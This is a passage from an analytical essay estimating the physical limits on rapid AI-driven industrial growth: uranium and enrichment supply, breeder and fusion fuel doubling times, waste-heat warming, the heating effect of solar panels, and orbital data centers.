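Mines might be the tighter limit. They produced 61,924 tonnes of uranium in 2024, and output would have to rise more than twelvefold for reactors to supply all of today's electricity. A new uranium mine can take 15 to 20 years to develop, according to Xataka's *El mundo tiene uranio suficiente para la expansión nuclear*. Olympic Dam in Australia holds 17% of identified uranium resources. It produces uranium alongside copper, according to NEA and IAEA's *Uranium 2024* (2025), so its output depends partly on copper mining.

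Kazakhstan is the best example of faster growth. Its uranium output rose from about 4,400 tonnes in 2005 to 21,300 in 2012, doubling about every three years, and grew 65% in 2009 alone. Companies there pump acid through wells to dissolve the uranium underground, so they don't have to dig a pit or grind ore. This method works only in porous, water-filled rock.

### Enrichment

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Most reactors need fuel with 3–5%, so plants turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, which separate the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest. The amount of natural uranium needed for each tonne of fuel is

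tonnes of uranium per tonne of fuel = (p − w) / (f − w)

where p is the share of uranium-235 in the fuel, f is its share in natural uranium and w is its share in the waste. With 4.5% in the fuel and 0.25% in the waste, a tonne of fuel takes 9.2 tonnes of uranium. Running the centrifuges longer could reduce the share left in the waste to 0.15%. This would save 16% of the uranium but take 28% more enrichment work. On the test path, the saving would be worth about three months of growth.

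The world's enrichment plants can supply about 60 million separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment) a year. Generating all of today's electricity from fission would take nearly ten times as much. Centrifuges use only about 0.1% of the power that the fuel later produces, so their electricity use wouldn't prevent this expansion. Factories could also mass-produce centrifuges, since an enrichment plant consists of thousands of identical machines.

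The main obstacle to expanding enrichment is political. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and reaching reactor grade takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Governments therefore restrict who may build centrifuges. Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and the United States is trying to reduce its dependence on imported fuel. USGS's *Uranium* (2025) reports that Congress provided $2.7 billion in 2024 for American uranium and fuel production.

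### Why breeder reactors can't double every year

Breeder reactors make more fuel than they burn. They surround the fuel with uranium-238, which makes up more than 99% of natural uranium and is mostly useless in ordinary reactors. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239, which can fuel a reactor. Breeders could in principle get up to 200 times as much energy from each tonne of uranium as ordinary reactors do. That would make uranium resources last seven or eight years longer on the test path.

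But a new breeder needs several tonnes of plutonium to start, and it has to come from older breeders or other reactors. If breeders supply each other, the time it takes for their fuel to double is

doubling time = 0.693 × M / ((B − 1) × b)

where M is the plutonium in use per gigawatt, including fuel being recycled, b is the amount burned per year (about 0.9 tonnes) and B is the breeding ratio, the amount of new fuel made for each unit burned. The table uses rough values and ignores downtime and recycling losses.

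| Type of breeder | Breeding ratio | Plutonium per GW (tonnes) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary design | 1.2 | 5 | 19 |
| Built to breed quickly | 1.3 | 4 | 10 |
| Close to the physical limit | 1.8 | 3 | 2.9 |

If each gigawatt of breeder capacity needs 4 tonnes of plutonium, doubling capacity every year would take a breeding ratio of about 4, which is physically impossible. Each neutron that plutonium absorbs in a breeder releases about 2.5 new ones on average. One of these has to keep the chain reaction going, which leaves at most 1.5 to make new fuel. Some uranium-238 atoms also split and release a few more neutrons, but the ratio still can't get much above 1.8. Engineers could instead try to use less plutonium per gigawatt, but the same heat would then come from a smaller core, which is harder to cool.

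Builders could avoid the slow start by fueling the first breeders with enriched uranium. If each gigawatt needed 5 tonnes of uranium-235, the 8.1 million tonnes of identified uranium resources could start about 7,500 GW of breeders, enough to generate almost twice as much electricity as the world does today. After that, unless miners found more uranium, breeder capacity could grow only as fast as the existing breeders produced fuel for new ones.

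Breeder reactors also have a poor record so far. France spent about 65 billion francs on Superphénix, a 1.2 GW breeder that Grubler describes as unsuccessful. India began building a 500-megawatt prototype in 2004, and the World Nuclear Association still counted it as under construction in 2026.

### Uranium from seawater

The ocean holds about 4.5 billion tonnes of uranium, more than 500 times the identified resources on land. If reactors could use all of it, they could supply all electricity on the test path for about 12 years instead of three.

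Each cubic meter of seawater contains only 3.3 milligrams of uranium. Pumping the water up 10 meters would take about a fifth of the electricity that ordinary reactors could generate from its uranium, by the formula used earlier for copper and lithium. Researchers have therefore mostly tried hanging absorbent plastic fibers in ocean currents. After some weeks they pull the fibers up, wash off the uranium with acid and reuse the fibers.

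In the best-known trial, a Japanese team hung about 350 kg of fabric off the country's northern coast between 1999 and 2001. The fabric collected about 1 kg of uranium in 240 days. At that rate, supplying 770,000 tonnes of uranium a year would take nearly 180 million tonnes of fabric, more than all the textile fiber the world makes in a year. Later fibers have absorbed several times as much in tests, though seaweed and other marine life reduce the yield in the open sea.

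Published cost estimates for the uranium range from roughly $400 to more than $1,000 a kilogram, but nobody has produced enough to check them. Even $1,000 would add only about 2.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the cost might be acceptable. It is less certain whether factories could make and deploy the fibers fast enough. Breeder reactors would need about one two-hundredth as much uranium, so less than a million tonnes of fabric could supply them.

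### How close is fusion?

Fusion reactors would release energy by joining light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. Nearly all the leading projects plan to use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because they fuse at the lowest temperature, though still over 100 million degrees. No fusion machine has yet supplied electricity to a grid.

In 2022 lasers at the National Ignition Facility in California delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. The largest fusion project, ITER in France, should produce 500 megawatts of heat from 50 megawatts delivered to its fuel, but it won't generate electricity. It is expected to begin using tritium in 2039, according to *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026).

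Private companies have promised faster results. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has aimed to start its SPARC test machine in 2027 and to open a 400-megawatt power station in Virginia in the early 2030s. Helion signed a contract in 2023 to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028. Fusion companies have often missed their deadlines, but AI might help them solve the remaining problems, so it's hard to say whether fusion will be ready when full automation arrives.

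### The tritium problem

Deuterium is plentiful in seawater, but tritium is radioactive, with a half-life of 12.3 years, so hardly any exists in nature. *Science of Nuclear Fusion* puts the world's commercial stock at around 30 kg, which comes mainly from fission reactors cooled with heavy water.

The burn rate in *Simultaneous Enhancement of Tritium Burn Efficiency and Fusion Power* (2024) implies that a fusion plant burns about 56 kg of tritium a year for each gigawatt of fusion power. A plant that supplies a gigawatt of electricity needs about 2.8 GW of fusion power, so it would burn nearly 160 kg a year and use up the entire commercial stock in about ten weeks.

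Fusion plants would therefore have to make their own tritium. Each fusion reaction releases a neutron, which can turn a lithium atom into tritium and helium. The walls absorb some neutrons, so designers add beryllium or lead, whose atoms can release two neutrons when hit by one. A plant with a tritium breeding ratio of 1.1 would make 10% more tritium than it burned and could save the surplus to start new plants.

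How fast the number of plants could grow depends on how much tritium each one holds. Only a small share of the fuel burns each time it passes through the machine. Pumps remove the rest, and other equipment purifies it and sends it back. The tritium in this loop is roughly

tritium in the loop = tritium burned per day × processing time in days / share burned per pass

The table shows what this implies for a gigawatt of fusion power if processing takes one day and the breeding ratio is 1.1.

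| Share burned per pass | Tritium kept in reserve | Total tritium (kg) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 3 | 5 months |
| 1% | None | 15 | 2.2 years |
| 5% | Five days' supply | 18 | 2.8 years |

Published estimates of the doubling time for tritium vary just as widely. *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009), a skeptical review, cites calculations that doubling in one year would take a breeding ratio of about 1.5, or 2.6 if only 1% of the fuel burned per pass. A ratio that high is probably out of reach. But *Yinsen* (2026), a design study for a small reactor for ships and remote sites, calculates a doubling time of 69 days. In its model, starting each megawatt of fusion power takes 0.43 grams of tritium, so the present stock could start about 70 GW.

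The difference comes mostly from how quickly the equipment can recycle unburned tritium, which no one has demonstrated at a power station. So tritium might not prevent a yearly doubling, whereas plutonium almost certainly would. The small starting stock is also less of a barrier because ordinary fission reactors can make more tritium if operators put lithium in them, as the United States already does for its nuclear weapons.

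Other materials could run short. Some fusion designs need several hundred tonnes of beryllium per plant, more than the world mines in a year, though lead could replace it. Most designs also need lithium enriched in lithium-6, the isotope that produces tritium most easily, and few facilities can enrich lithium.

Even with quick tritium recycling, fusion would take years to supply much electricity. If plants held 3 kg of tritium per gigawatt of fusion power, 30 kg could start plants supplying about 3.5 GW of electricity. If the number of plants then doubled every five months, they would take six to seven years to catch up with electricity demand on the test path. This would require builders to finish each new plant as soon as its fuel was ready.

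## Sunlight and waste heat: the ceiling on energy use on Earth

If builders could supply enough reactors or solar panels for the test path, the next problem would be heat. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can shed more heat only by getting warmer. Solar power adds less heat than nuclear power, but the amount of sunlight that reaches the land limits how much solar power people can generate.

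### The Earth's energy budget

Above the atmosphere, sunlight carries about 1,360 watts per square meter. The Earth intercepts as much of it as a flat disc of the same radius would, or roughly 173,000 TW. Clouds, ice and land reflect about 30% of this back to space, and the air, land and sea absorb the other 122,000 TW. A sphere has four times the surface area of a disc, so the average over the whole planet is

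absorbed sunlight = 1,360 × (1 − 0.3) / 4 = 238 watts per square meter

The Earth's temperature stays steady when it radiates as much energy to space, as infrared, as it absorbs from sunlight. The power a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Without greenhouse gases, the Earth would balance at about −18°C. These gases absorb much of the outgoing infrared, so the surface averages about 15°C.

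The 20 TW of primary energy that people use adds 0.04 watts per square meter to this budget. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) compares this with the 2.7 watts per square meter of forcing from the greenhouse gases that people have added. Waste heat is therefore a negligible cause of warming today. It is only about half the heat that radioactive decay releases inside the Earth.

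### How much would added heat warm the planet?

The Earth's surface covers 510 trillion square meters, so a forcing of 1 watt per square meter takes 510 TW. The warming it eventually causes is

eventual warming = Q / λ

where Q is the forcing and λ is the extra heat that the planet radiates for each degree of warming. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air produces a forcing of about 3.9 watts per square meter and, by the central estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, an eventual warming of about 3°C. That makes λ about 1.3.

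| Waste heat (TW) | Forcing (watts per square meter) | Eventual warming (°C) | Years on test path | Years with two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (today) | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 510 | 1 | 0.8 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| 2,000 | 3.9 | 3 | 6.6 | 13 |
| 4,000 | 7.8 | 6 | 7.6 | 15 |

This warming would add to any from greenhouse gases. At today's growth rate, waste heat would take about 270 years to reach 2,000 TW.

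The Panel's likely range for warming from doubled carbon dioxide is 2.5°C to 4°C. On the test path, that uncertainty moves the date for a given amount of warming by less than half a year. It is harder to say how much warming counts as a limit. Factories could keep running, as they could with warming from fossil fuels, so the 6.6-year date is when people and wildlife would suffer serious harm, rather than when industry would physically have to stop.

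### Why the warming would lag

The ocean delays warming because it takes a lot of heat to warm water. If people started releasing a steady extra 2,000 TW, the top hundred meters of the sea would warm over a decade or so, while currents carried heat into the deep ocean, which would take centuries to warm fully. Much of the 3°C of warming would happen within a few decades, and the rest would follow slowly.

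When waste heat grows exponentially, the temperature lags much further behind. If only the top hundred meters of the ocean stored heat, the warming at any moment would be roughly

warming so far = Q / (λ + gC)

where g is the growth rate and C is the heat the upper ocean takes up per degree. On the test path, gC is about 6.4, almost five times as large as λ. Waste heat of 2,000 TW would therefore have warmed the planet by only about 0.5°C when the economy reached it. By the time the warming reached 3°C, in the tenth year, people would be releasing nearly 12,000 TW, enough to cause about 18°C of warming in the end. Land would warm faster than this average, because the ground stores less heat than the sea.

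Acting only after the damage occurs would be too late. But warming from waste heat is easier to reverse than warming from carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries. Machines stop adding heat once they are turned off, and the planet can then begin to cool.

### Local heat

Waste heat is already noticeable in places that use a lot of energy. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux* gives averages of 0.39 watts per square meter for the continental United States and 0.68 for western Europe, which is up to 40% of the local forcing from carbon dioxide. In cities it is typically 15 to 50 watts per square meter, according to Skeptical Science's *Greenhouse warming 100 times greater than waste heat*, and it can reach several hundred in the centers of large cities in cold climates.

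If western Europe kept its present share of the world's energy use, its average heat release would reach 15 watts per square meter after about four and a half years on the test path. The whole region, including farms and forests, would then release as much heat per square meter as a city does now.

Wind carries heat away, so companies could avoid the worst local effects by building in remote places or along cold coasts. They would also have to cool the machines. A gigawatt of computers on one square kilometer gives off 1,000 watts per square meter, about as much as full sunlight. Evaporating fresh water could cool a few such sites, but removing 2,000 TW this way would take about four times the flow of the Amazon. Most sites would need seawater or large dry-air coolers, and these only move the heat elsewhere on the planet.

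### Do solar panels heat the planet less than reactors?

Reactors release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei. A typical fission plant turns a third of its heat into electricity, which also becomes heat when someone uses it, so each watt of electricity adds 3 watts of heat to the planet. Fusion plants would add about as much. Their fuel could last far longer than the climate could tolerate the heat. Based on the estimate of the ocean's deuterium in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026), plants that ran on deuterium alone could power the test path for about 34 years.

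Solar panels use sunlight that would have reached the ground anyway. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar-powered computing "thermodynamically safe" for this reason. That goes too far, because panels are darker than most deserts and absorb sunlight that sand would have reflected. The extra heat is

extra heat per square meter = I × (R − P)

where I is the average sunlight over day and night, R is the share that the ground reflects and P is the share that the panel reflects. The electricity needs no separate entry, because its energy is part of the sunlight the panel absorbed.

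In a bright desert, sunlight might average 250 watts per square meter. If sand reflects 40% of it and solar panels reflect 10%, the panels add 75 watts of heat per square meter. If they turn 20% of the sunlight into usable electricity, they supply 50 watts, so they add 1.5 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. On dark land that gets 200 watts of sunlight per square meter and reflects 15% of it, the same panels supply 40 watts of electricity and add only 10 watts of heat.

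| Source | Heat added per watt of electricity | Electricity when added heat reaches 2,000 TW (TW) | Years on test path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 3 | 670 | 6.6 |
| Panels on bright desert | 1.5 | 1,300 | 7.6 |
| Panels on dark land | 0.25 | 8,000 | 10.2 |

The dates assume an all-electric economy that starts with 6.7 TW of electricity, a third of today's primary energy. Moving from reactors to desert panels postpones them by only one year. The desert figure is slightly pessimistic, because clouds and air would have absorbed some of the sunlight that the sand reflected.

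Balbi and Lingam apply the same reasoning to a whole planet and find that perfect solar collectors would add at most about 30% as much heat as the power they supply. They call this a lower bound for real panels, which turn much of the light they absorb directly into heat.

Panel designers could reduce the heat that solar panels add. About a fifth of the energy in sunlight is at wavelengths too long for silicon to use. A panel that reflected this light instead of absorbing it would add only about 0.5 watts of heat per watt of electricity in the desert, and on dark land it would cool the planet slightly.

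### How much electricity could the land supply?

The world's land covers about 149 million square kilometers. At 40 watts per square meter, panels on all of it would supply

149 trillion square meters × 40 watts = about 6,000 TW

That is nearly 11 doublings from today's average of 3.6 TW of electricity. If solar power also had to replace fuels, the starting point would be 6.7 TW, a little less than ten doublings from the ceiling.

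Nobody would want to cover all of it. The table uses rounded land areas, and its last row assumes the stronger desert sunlight.

| Land covered with panels | Area (million square kilometers) | Electricity (TW) | Doublings from today's electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All land | 149 | 6,000 | 10.7 |
| All except ice, forests, cropland and towns | 77 | 3,100 | 9.7 |
| Deserts and other barren land | 28 | 1,100 | 8.3 |
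| A fifth of the Sahara | 1.8 | 90 | 4.7 |

Keeping solar panels off forests, cropland, ice and towns removes only one doubling of potential energy use, and keeping them off grasslands too removes a little over one more. Covering every sea with floating panels, as well as all the land, would raise the total to about 19,000 TW and add less than two doublings. Even if perfect collectors caught all the sunlight reaching the planet, primary energy use could double yearly from today's level for only about 13 years.

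Solar panels would also cause serious warming before they covered all the land. If land reflects a quarter of the sunlight on average, covering all of it with panels that reflect a tenth would add about 4,500 TW of heat, enough for nearly 7°C of eventual warming. Beaming power down from collectors in orbit would warm the Earth too, because that energy would otherwise have missed it.

### What climate models show for the Sahara

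In 2021 the climate scientist Zhengyao Lu and colleagues simulated solar farms in the Sahara. Covering a fifth of the desert warmed it by about 1.5°C and the world by 0.16°C on average. Covering half warmed the desert by about 2.5°C and the world by 0.39°C. The simple formula above gives global warming of about 0.2°C and 0.5°C for the same areas, so it is roughly right and perhaps a little high.

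In the simulation, the regional effects were larger than the average effects. Hot air rose over the dark panels and drew in moist air from the ocean, which brought more rain to the desert. The tropical rain belt moved north, and the Amazon became drier. A project that supplied 25 times today's electricity could therefore damage a rainforest on another continent, even though it barely changed the world's average temperature.

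Balbi and Lingam note that other studies disagree about whether solar farms warm or cool their surroundings. Both can happen, because the panels absorb more sunlight than the bare ground would but export some of the energy as electricity. In the desert example, the panels absorb an extra 75 watts per square meter and export 50, so the site gains 25. On dark land, they absorb an extra 10 and export 40, so the site loses 30. The exported electricity turns into heat wherever people use it.

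### Earlier warnings about waste heat

Scientists have made this argument for more than half a century. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko wrote in 1969 that, at the growth rates of the time, the heat people produce would rival the heat from the sun in less than two hundred years. In 2008 the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson estimated that waste heat would warm the planet by 3°C in about 320 years and by 10°C in about 450, as quoted in Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*. He assumed that use of non-renewable energy would grow by 1% a year in rich countries, and by 5% in poorer ones until they caught up.

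*Limits to Clean Energy* (2008), a blog post on Chaisson's paper, notes that if everyone used energy at a high American rate, the forcing would be only about a third of a watt per square meter. It also reports his argument that continued growth would make this margin less comfortable than it looks. That level of use amounts to 170 TW, which the test path passes in a little over three years. The small forcing is reassuring in an economy where people's needs set the demand, but machines that build more machines need not stop at what people want to consume.

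In *Limits to economic growth*, Murphy (2022) calculated that if energy use kept growing at its recent rate of about 2.3% a year, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He presents this as proof that such growth can't continue, and he expects energy use to peak much sooner for other reasons. In *Murphy's Law*, a reply to an earlier version of the argument, the economist Noah Smith wrote that it was correct but concerned a future too distant to matter.

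Balbi and Lingam chose temperature thresholds below the boiling point of water. A rapid warming of about 6°C might be enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide. At a surface temperature of about 42°C, so much water vapor would reach the upper atmosphere that the planet would gradually lose its oceans to space. They find that a civilization whose energy use grows by about 1% a year would make its planet uninhabitable within about a thousand years.

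Nachtrieb and Smith give by far the earliest date. They calculate that the Earth's surface would reach 100°C in 67 years if energy use grew by 15% a year. They took that rate from data centers, which used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, but applied it to all energy use from the start. If only data centers grew by 15% a year, they would take a little over a century to release that much heat. The formula also starts from the temperature the Earth would have without greenhouse gases, and starting from the actual temperature shortens the 67 years to about 62. Nachtrieb and Smith conclude that civilization must expand into space, and one of them works for the rocket company Blue Origin.

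| Warning | Growth assumed | Threshold | Published time (years) | Time on test path (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaisson | 1–5% a year | 3°C of warming | 320 | 6.6 |
| Balbi and Lingam | about 1% a year | 42°C of warming | up to 1,000 | 12 |
| Murphy | 2.3% a year | Boiling | just over 400 | 14 |
| Nachtrieb and Smith | 15% a year | Boiling | 67 | 14 |

The last column uses each paper's own formula, except for Chaisson's, where it uses the 2,000 TW calculated above. The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that boiling is far too high a threshold, because people would die long before then.

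The formulas also underestimate small amounts of warming because they leave out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapor that warm air holds and the dark sea that melting ice exposes. Balbi and Lingam's formula gives 1.2°C for 2,000 TW, compared with 3°C with feedbacks included. On the test path, leaving out the feedbacks makes the predicted date for a given amount of warming a little over a year too late.

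### Could output grow without more heat?

Economists usually answer that growth needn't use more energy. The energy used per dollar of world output has fallen by about 1% a year, and people could spend more of their money on things that take little energy, such as art or counseling. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025) calculates that past improvements in productivity could support growth of 1.2% a year in population and income combined without greater resource use. In its model, waste heat either stops growth in a few hundred years or never does, depending on which plausible assumptions are used.

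Murphy doubts that the economy can keep growing forever without using more energy. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the best possible efficiency. If the economy grew tenfold every century while its physical part stayed the same size, that part would fall from half of all spending to 0.5% in 200 years. He thinks food and energy could never become so cheap, because one person could then buy up the whole supply and raise the price.

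*Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025) adds waste heat to a standard growth model. In the model, technology improves by 1.9% a year, and rising temperatures reduce both output and later growth. If heat per unit of output falls by 0.4% a year, as it has since 1970, waste heat cuts output by 19% in 2200 and by 67% in 2300. If it falls by more than 1.9% a year, there is no damage. In the long run, the economy can grow only as fast as its heat per unit of output falls. The model probably overstates the losses because it holds saving and innovation fixed, whereas people would work harder on the problem as it got worse.

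By the same rule, holding waste heat steady on the test path would require halving the heat per unit of physical output every year. Electrification could cut energy use to about a third, and the best metal plants, which use about twice the chemical minimum, could at most halve theirs. If every industry could make both savings in full, heat would fall to a sixth and the limit would be reached 2.6 years later. Shifting spending toward art and counseling wouldn't help, because the test path measures physical output.

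Zhu and Zhu suggest that AI could offset its own heat by cutting waste elsewhere. For example, computing better routes for the world's 40,000 large ships might take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours and save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. They don't quantify the total savings. Even if AI halved all other energy use, growth on the test path would cancel the gain in a year.

### The minimum energy of computation

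Computing has much more room to improve than metalworking. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

minimum heat per bit = kT × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, estimate that a language model uses about 1.8 joules to produce a token, a piece of text three or four characters long. They put the minimum for a token at 12 bits' worth of erasure, which is 5 × 10¹⁹ times less.

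That comparison is too optimistic, because it counts only the bits in the answer. Producing a token takes about a trillion arithmetic operations, each of which erases many bits. A fairer measure is the heat from a single switching operation in a chip, which the paper puts at 1,000 to a million times Landauer's minimum. If chips reached that minimum, the amount of computing could double 10 to 20 times without producing more heat. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could in principle produce less heat than this minimum, but nobody has built one that does useful work at large scale.

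More efficient chips may not reduce total energy use. Litowitz and colleagues report that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about tenfold a year, partly because each token takes less energy, and they argue that cheaper tokens have led people to use many more. An industrial explosion would also need furnaces, mills and trucks, and more efficient chips don't reduce the energy needed to smelt iron.

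### Reflecting sunlight to make room for heat

People could also offset waste heat by reducing how much sunlight the Earth absorbs. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the air, shades in space and moving the planet to a wider orbit. Offsetting 2,000 TW of waste heat would require reducing sunlight by about 1.6%. A shade between the Earth and the sun would need an area of at least 2 million square kilometers, roughly the size of Mexico.

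Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would be quicker. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put about 15 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide there and cooled the planet by about 0.5°C for a year or two. Offsetting 3°C would probably take more than 15 million tonnes every year, because the particles fall out. The particles would also change rainfall, and if the spraying stopped while the factories kept running, the warming it had prevented would arrive within a decade or two.

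Removing greenhouse gases is safer, though slower. Removing all the greenhouse gases people have added would make room for about 1,400 TW of waste heat, enough for about nine more months on the test path.

Shading could provide more time than that, but the amount needed would double every year along with the heat. Offsetting 20,000 TW, which the test path reaches in its tenth year, would require blocking 16% of the sunlight, and crops and solar panels would lose that light too. Less than three years later, waste heat would equal all the sunlight the Earth now absorbs, so offsetting it would require blocking all of that sunlight.

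## Moving industry off Earth

The last way around the heat limit is to release the heat away from Earth. Companies have begun with the smallest version of this, putting computers built on Earth into orbit. Robots might later build factories from lunar or asteroid material, which would also avoid the limits on mining. Eventually, machines could surround the Sun and collect much of its energy.

### Data centers in orbit

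SpaceX has the largest plan. In January 2026 it asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite radio links, for permission to launch up to a million data-center satellites. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the company described them as a first step toward harnessing the Sun's full power. In November 2026 the FCC approved the system, which SpaceX calls Starmind. Mathur reports in *Data centres in space?* that SpaceX must begin deploying the satellites by November 2033 and launch half of them by November 2038. The company hopes to launch the first in the second half of 2027.

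Other companies have launched very little hardware, and the two satellites described here together use about as much power as an electric kettle. Starcloud, a startup, launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100 processor in November 2025 and has applied to launch 88,000 satellites, according to Advanced Television's *Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites* (2026). Google launched a prototype in October 2026 with four AI chips and 1,000 watts of solar power, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*.

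SpaceX's first design, AI1, would supply 120 kilowatts of computing on average, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite*. The licensed satellites would average 175 kilowatts, so a million of them would supply 175 gigawatts. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* compares this with the average of 55 gigawatts that the world's data centers used in 2025. But SpaceX has warned investors that the plan is unproven and may never make money, according to Satellite Today (2026).

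### Sunlight and cooling

A satellite that orbits above the line between day and night can keep its panels in full sunlight, about 1,360 watts per square meter, almost all the time. The panels on the AI1 data center satellite would produce 250 watts per square meter, according to Punto Informatico's *Elon Musk mostra il satellite AI1 per data center orbitale*. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) assumes 400 watts for more efficient panels. Panels on the ground average about 40 watts per square meter over day and night.

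Cooling is harder in orbit than on the ground because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A satellite can only radiate it, and a flat panel that radiates from both sides gives off

heat = 2 × ε × σ × T⁴ × A

where ε is the panel's emissivity (about 0.95 for a good radiator), σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, T is the absolute temperature and A is the panel's area.

| Radiator temperature | Heat radiated (watts per square meter) | Area for 120 kilowatts (square meters) | Area for 1 TW (square kilometers) |
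|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 800 | 150 | 1,250 |
| 60°C | 1,330 | 90 | 750 |
| 97°C | 2,020 | 59 | 500 |

AI1 would have 110 square meters of radiators. If both sides radiate, they could shed 120 kilowatts of heat at about 45°C, which is cool enough for the chips. By comparison, the International Space Station needs 422 square meters to shed about half as much heat, according to Telepolis' *Serwerownia w kosmosie. Musk odpala projekt AI1*.

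The licensed satellite may be harder to cool. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* lists the same radiator area but up to 250 kilowatts of power. To shed that much heat continuously, the radiators would have to run at almost 110°C, hotter than the 97°C at which Musk says AI chips can operate. At the satellite's average power of 175 kilowatts, they would have to run at only about 75°C. Heat from the Earth would add several degrees in either case.

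*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a lighter design that could do without separate radiators by spreading the chips over the back of the solar array. A thin sheet that absorbed 90% of the sunlight and radiated from both sides would settle at about 55°C. Cooling is therefore physically possible, though it adds area and mass.

### Launching a terawatt a year

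Musk has claimed that SpaceX could eventually launch 1 TW of computing a year from Earth. The table shows the mass this would require at different weights per kilowatt, and the number of flights it would require of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, if each carried 200 tonnes.

| Basis | Mass (kg per kilowatt) | Mass for 1 TW (million tonnes) | Starship flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's target | 10 | 10 | 50,000 |
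| AI1 | 14 | 14 | 71,000 |
| *Orbital Data Centers* | 40 | 40 | 200,000 |

The last row comes from the cost figures in *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which imply about 40 kg per kilowatt. Canales (2026) calculates in *Starmind* that US authorities have so far approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year. At AI1's weight, launching 1 TW a year would take about 490 times that many launches. If launches doubled every year, reaching that rate would take about nine years.

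Even 200 tonnes per flight is optimistic. Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026) reports that Starship carried 26 Starlink internet satellites on each of its flights in September and November 2026. If each weighed the 2 tonnes that van Berkel lists for that model, the load was about 52 tonnes.

Fuel is less of a problem. A Starship launch burns roughly 1,100 tonnes of methane, which holds about 55 terajoules of energy. A 200-tonne payload of AI1 satellites would generate that much energy in about six weeks.

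Launch costs might also become manageable. Van Berkel expects Starship to bring the price down to $200 per kilogram. A gigawatt of AI1 satellites would then cost about $3 billion to launch, whereas a one-gigawatt data center on the ground costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build. But the satellites would cost much more than the launch. Canales reviewed four independent cost models and found that computing in orbit would cost 1.5 to more than 3 times as much as on the ground. He used to work at Viasat, a satellite company that asked the FCC to reject Starmind, but SpaceX has an interest in the opposite conclusion.

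The best use for orbital computers may be running AI models that are already trained. Training a large model requires thousands of processors to exchange data constantly, and van Berkel finds that laser links between satellites would carry much less data than the cables in a data center. He thinks running trained models in orbit may be feasible, but training the largest ones there is unlikely to be competitive.

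### How much would this relieve the Earth?

Satellites in low orbit would still heat the Earth, because it is close enough to intercept much of the heat they radiate. By a rough calculation, a satellite 600 km above the line between day and night sends about a quarter of its heat toward the Earth. Its panels absorb three to five watts of sunlight for each watt of electricity they produce, and all of that energy leaves the satellite as heat. The satellite therefore sends about 1 watt of heat to the Earth for each watt of electricity. A reactor adds three times as much, and panels on bright desert also add more, but panels on dark land add only about a quarter as much.

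Putting the satellites in a higher orbit would largely solve this problem. From 36,000 km up, less than 1% of their heat would reach the Earth, though lifting them that high takes more fuel.

Moving computing to orbit also reduces only the heat from computing. Data centers use about 0.3% of the world's primary energy, so moving all of today's data centers off Earth would offset less than two days of growth on the test path. Computing would probably use a much larger share of energy in an economy run by AI. But even if it used half, moving all of it to a high orbit would delay the heat limit by only a year.

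The satellites would still use the Earth's metals and factories. Launching 14 million tonnes of them a year would take material weighing almost a fifth as much as the aluminum that smelters produce annually. Satellites like these last about five years and then burn up in the atmosphere, so their metal can't be recycled.

Burning up so many satellites could also alter the upper atmosphere. Van Berkel cites a simulation in which 10,000 tonnes of satellites burned up each year, leaving aluminum oxide particles that changed temperatures high in the atmosphere by about 1.5°C. Launching 1 TW a year at AI1's weight would eventually mean burning up 1,400 times that mass each year.

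### Factories on the Moon

Factories that used lunar material would avoid Earth's ore limits and most of the cost of launch. Reaching escape speed from the Moon takes about 2.8 gigajoules per tonne, compared with 63 from Earth. The Moon also has no air to slow cargo down, so electric launchers on the surface could throw it into space without rockets.

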